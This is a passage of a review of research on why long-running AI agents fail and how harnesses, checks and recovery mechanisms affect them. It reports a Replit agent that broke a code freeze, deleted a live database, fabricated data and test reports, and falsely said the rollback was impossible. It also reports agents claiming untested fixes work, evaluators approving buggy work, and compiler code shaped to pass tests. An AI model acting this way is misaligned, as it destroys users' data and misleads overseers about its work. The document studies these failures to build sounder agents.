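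Going back to an earlier saved state doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it did to other systems, such as renaming the account, and can lead it to repeat a payment. The 95 runs provide little evidence about such effects, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

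In the full Who&When set, 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended before the agents could recover, because the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those failures. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's labels.

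The crashes also complicate the use of Who&When to test automatic diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step. A method could lose points for not naming an agent when the harness had produced the answer.

### Symptoms and their causes

A MAST label describes the symptom of a failure, and the same symptom can have several causes. Wang and colleagues assigned the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a faulty handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier would need a source to detect an invented fact and the user's original request to detect a faulty handoff.

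One of the published MAST runs shows how an error can change form as it passes between agents. A coding system had to fix a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, which nobody operated, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent then described how the test should go and claimed the problem was solved, but added that "the above output is just an example". Despite this caveat, the planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the fix tested and ended the task.

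Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, instead asked how failures change as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. They measured length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeated mistakes didn't make a task count as longer.

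Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate would make the fall steepest at the start, so this pattern suggests that errors become more likely as tasks grow. METR's data seem to show the opposite, but they mix easy tasks with hard ones.

A model sorted the failures into seven categories. It attributed 72.5% to what happened during the run, such as bad plans, misunderstood instructions and accumulated errors, and the other 27.5% to lost memories, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Zhao and colleagues attributed 30.7% of failures to false assumptions alone, so the two classifications don't match closely.

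The labels are uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people's labels for 40 runs agreed at 0.61. The model's labels agreed with one person's at 0.84, but a second person might have disagreed with the model more often.

### Faults introduced on purpose

Researchers who start from a failure have to infer its cause. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by interfering with messages between agents and comparing the results with normal runs of the same tasks. They carried out more than 29,000 runs, using 100 tasks, three models and three ways of connecting the agents.

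| Study | Runs | How the researchers identified errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed | Claude read each run |
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 184 failed | Three experts read the runs |
| Cemri and colleagues, MAST | More than 1,600 | Experts developed the categories, and a model applied them |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | A model drafted labels, and people decided |
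| Wang, Bai and colleagues | More than 3,100 | A model labelled failures, with a check on 40 runs |
| Zhou and colleagues | More than 29,000 | They introduced the faults themselves |

Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure. That figure includes tasks that would have failed without the fault. It also includes some correct answers, because the scoring could count an answer as a failure if the agents had not received the right supporting evidence.

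Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, and zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived. Kraishan found the same pattern with faulty tool results.

Whether a faulted run succeeded seemed to depend heavily on how the agents were connected. In the sequential layout, a worker passed its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to a decision-making agent, and 3.3% of faulted runs succeeded. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegated the work and judged the result, and 3.2% succeeded. The "flat" layout added a direct route from the worker to the decision-making agent, and 53.0% succeeded.

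But a second route helps only if it carries information that the fault hasn't reached. Five of the six types of fault in the main experiment affected the handoff that this extra route bypassed. When Zhou and colleagues introduced faults earlier, before the worker had sent its evidence, the flat layout's advantage was less than one percentage point.

A later observation can serve the same purpose. In some website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool's result before it reached the other agents. In 82 of 110 runs, the agents later received another table of results, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The other 28 runs, in which the agents received no other table, all failed.

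### Which checks would help

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached the errors in their 95 runs. An independent judge that read the unused evidence came first, at 74%, followed by a fixed statement of the task and its limits, at 67%. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have reached 43%, a rule for stopping stalled runs 40%, and recording the source of every stored fact 38%. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with these controls, so the figures don't show how often the controls would have worked.

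Zhao and colleagues tested something close to the independent judge by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and predict whether it had passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the doomed runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. A judge may miss an error even with the evidence in its input, as models often do when they review their own work.

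In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues did rerun agents with protection added. Resending lost messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of the 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing or inconsistent fixed the other 32.1%. The two methods didn't fix any of the same failures, so an agent needs both. But they knew which faults to expect, and a real system may have others.

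Fetching evidence again worked only if the new copy was sound. In one test of the sequential layout, combined protection raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18 when only the first handoff was corrupt, but no runs succeeded when the same fault also affected the replacement.

### A model with three states

The on-track and off-track model assumes that an agent can always recover. Wang and colleagues add a third state for irreversible failures. An agent is clean if no error affects its work, contaminated if an error remains but recovery is possible, and failed if recovery is impossible. At each step, the agent moves between these states with fixed probabilities.

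| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance of a new error, r the chance of recovery, and b the chance that contamination becomes irreversible. The agent survives until it reaches the failed state. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration, not from measurements. With these values, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to 0.6. The table shows survival for other values of r and longer runs.

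| Chance of recovery per step, r | Survival at 100 steps | Survival at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 31% | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 7% |

At r = 0.25, a contaminated agent has about an 83% chance, r / (r + b), of recovering before it fails. But it keeps making new errors, and each one can lead to permanent failure. Its chance of survival therefore eventually falls to zero unless q or b is zero, unlike the chance of being on track in the two-state model.

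In real agents, r and b aren't constant. If they were, errors that ended in recovery would last as long on average as errors that became permanent. Zhao and colleagues found a median of one step between a decisive error and the point of no return, but five steps for a successful recovery. Some errors evidently become permanent almost at once, so a check has very little time to catch them.

Lowering b can therefore matter as much as raising r. With r still at 0.25, reducing b from 0.05 to 0.005 raises survival at 1,000 steps from 1% to about 59%. An agent that reserves a table without paying and confirms the date with the host before writing to the guests may still make the same mistakes, but more of them can be undone.

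## Coding agents that work for hours or days

Coding agents can run unattended for longer than most agents, partly because tests can reveal a bad edit and version control can undo it. In early 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic wrote a working C compiler in two weeks while a researcher improved their tests. But in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Both the model and the harness affect how long an agent can work safely. Comparisons that hold one of them fixed show that a harness helps most where the model is weak.

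### One session in Anthropic's harness

A large coding project fills many context windows, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes running Opus 4.5 in a loop, with compaction, to build a clone of the claude.ai website. The model tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the last one had done. Later sessions would see that some features worked and declare the job finished.

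Anthropic's harness therefore gives the first session a special prompt. The model expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with test steps, and marks them all as failing. It also writes a progress file and a script that starts the app, then makes a first commit (a saved version of the code) in Git, a version-control program. Later sessions use the same model and tools but follow a routine.

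| Part of the session | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Read the progress file, the commit history and the feature list | Guessing what earlier sessions did, or declaring the project finished too soon |
| Start the app and test its basic functions | Building a new feature on a broken app |
| Choose one unfinished feature | Trying to do everything at once |
| Edit the code and test the feature in a browser | Accepting a feature because the code looks right |
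| Commit the change | Losing the last working version after a bad edit |
| Mark the feature as passing and write notes | Leaving the next session with undocumented work |
| Start again with a fresh context | Losing track, or rushing to finish, as the context fills up |

Without browser tools, the model often ran some tests but still missed that a feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that browser tools greatly improved the model's results, although it couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used those alerts had more bugs.

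The model also marks the features it builds as passing. Later sessions choose only from features still marked as failing, so a wrong mark may remain until another test exposes it. The prompt forbids the model to remove or edit tests, and Anthropic stored the list in JSON because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. These measures discourage such changes but don't prevent them. Anthropic gave no success rates for this harness, so the only evidence that it works is its developers' description.

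### What Anthropic changed later

Context resets were the first part of the harness to be removed. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, and compaction didn't fix this. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Later versions of the harness ran as one long session with compaction.

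Agents also praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator uses the app in a browser and reports bugs. Before each block of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished, which for one block meant 27 criteria. The planner leaves out most technical detail because a wrong choice there would affect everything the generator built afterwards.

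The evaluator also needed correction. Early versions found real bugs, then classed them as not serious and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness read the logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote the evaluator's prompt over several rounds.

Anthropic compared this harness with Opus 4.5 working alone by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The model alone produced an app that looked right, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced playable games, though a character could sink into a platform. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, report that the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the solo run. The comparison covers only one run of each, and the person who built the harness judged the results.

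With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the division into blocks, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without it. This version built a music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator, which now tested only finished builds, found that the record button didn't capture sound. The evaluator couldn't judge the music because the model can't hear.

In the newest version, Claude writes a separate harness for each task and divides the work among agents that each have their own context. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* lists the errors this should reduce, such as Claude stopping after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, favouring its own findings, and losing track of the goal after repeated summaries. This approach can use far more tokens than an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*.

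### A compiler and a web browser

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a much simpler harness for a much larger project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C code into machine code. A loop started a new session whenever one ended, and no agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a small file to a shared folder, and Git blocked any second claim to the same task.

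The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Nobody supervised the sessions, but Carlini kept fixing the process around them. Carlini put the most effort into tests, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added checks that blocked such changes. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, and further rounds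 could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug.

The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of its limitations, but new features and fixes frequently broke something else.

The cost, the duration and the lack of supervision are Anthropic's own claims. But the code is public, and outsiders have examined it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes, and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner also found design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C code in general. Soon after the release, users reported that the compiler failed to compile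 even a "hello world" program on their machines because it couldn't find some standard files.

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced a larger project in which hundreds of agents using GPT-5.2 spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor had first let the agents coordinate as equals, but they held up one another's work and avoided difficult tasks. It then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out.

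Cursor's announcement showed a screenshot of the browser but no test scores. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't compile. They also disputed Cursor's claim that the browser was built from scratch, since it used existing components for tasks such as parsing web pages. Cursor fixed the build within days, and people could then load real pages in the browser, though with visible faults.

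Gorman (2026) argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that unattended runs often seem reliable because nobody notices the failures. The argument rests partly on mutation testing, which introduces small errors into a program to see whether its tests catch them. In projects whose owners believed an agent had worked reliably on its own, this usually revealed a high chance of undetected faults. The browser fits this account well, but the compiler fits it less well because Carlini also tested it on large programs written by other people, and a compiler is less likely to pass those tests by accident.

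### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it. The Register, Fortune and other outlets reported what happened, based on his posts and Replit's response.

1. Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by making up data and giving false reports about its tests.
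2. Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent could still write to the live database.
3. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.
4. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent admitted breaking the instruction and wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty.
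5. The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored.
6. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.
7. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

The agent's statement that it panicked is poor evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked about its misconduct. The command succeeded because the freeze existed only as text in the conversation and no software enforced it. A better model might have obeyed the instruction more often, but denying the agent permission to change the database would have protected the data even if it disobeyed.

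The agent's second error, the false claim about the rollback, could have been worse than the first. If Lemkin had believed it, a reversible mistake would have become permanent. In the three-state model, Replit's remedies mainly reduce b, the chance that an error becomes irreversible. Anthropic's hosted service for agents similarly keeps access tokens outside the environment where the model's code runs, so the code can't read them.

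### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness

In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton introduced the coding agent SWE-agent and made an early comparison of different interfaces for the same model. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 software faults with commands specially designed for viewing and editing files, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. The harness also rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error and told the model why.

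Even so, agents were less likely to succeed after a mistake. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Part of this drop may be because the edits that fail at first are probably harder.

Stronger models need less of this help. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) kept the basic loop fixed and varied planning, tools and context management across four models and 176 matched settings. Specialized tools helped models that were weaker at using a command line. The others did well with the command line alone, at much lower cost. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mostly saved money. Context management helped most when the context window was small, largely because it kept runs from overflowing the window. Making deleted text recoverable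 didn't improve accuracy, because the models rarely retrieved it.

Better records can still help agents finish their work. In *StateHarness*, Zhang (2026) had agents record their current problem, their findings, the files a change might affect and the work left to do. On RefactorBench, a test of restructuring code, the share of tasks that agents fully completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. On ChainSWE, the share of bugs they fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but they also broke more tests that had passed before.

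*Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) added an outer loop of planning, coding and independent testing to three existing pairs of harness and model. After three rounds, scores were on average 52% higher than when the same pairs worked alone. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation used in those rounds rather than from how the work was organised.

*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test of one model in eight harnesses, in which success ranged from 68% to 88%. The test had only 25 tasks, so the best harness solved 22 and the worst 17. If all eight harnesses had the same 78% chance of solving each task, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about that size. Luck would matter less if some tasks were easy for every harness and others impossible, but the test is still too small to rank the harnesses.

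Newer models also greatly improve results. When Carlini gave the compiler project to earlier Claude models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's compiler could build Linux. The tests may also have improved between attempts. METR's time horizons also rose steeply between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, using a scaffold that Prabaker and Wilson describe as minimal.

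Chen and colleagues write that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete, but they also list the division between model and harness as an open measurement problem. There may be no fixed division, because the value of a component depends on the model inside it. The context resets, for example, helped Sonnet 4.5 but did nothing for Opus 4.5. However, a component that blocks access to live data protects that data regardless of how the model behaves.

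### How companies run agents

Most companies don't let agents run for days. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who work with agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. They found that 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, 70% prompt existing models instead of changing their weights, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

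Short runs are a sensible response to compounding errors, because a person can correct a mistake before many later steps build on it. The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, so companies may allow longer runs now.

Some newer agents stay in service for weeks but work only in short bursts. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until a message or a timer wakes them, do some work, save a record of it and go back to sleep. The harness saves incoming events to a list before the agent acts on them, because otherwise a crash could lose an event, or two events arriving together could start competing runs.

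Agents that work for hours or days have to survive crashes and restarts. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. With durable execution, the software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the process crashes during the three weeks, the program runs again from the beginning, reads the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them, and resumes waiting.

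Anthropic uses a similar method in its hosted service, storing each session's log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

If the process crashes after the supplier accepts the order but before the software records it, the restarted program may still place a second order, unless the supplier's system accepts idempotency keys.

Durable execution also preserves wrong decisions. Suppose the agent misreads a quote and orders the wrong part. The software records the order as a completed step, so after a crash the program skips that step and resumes waiting for the wrong part.
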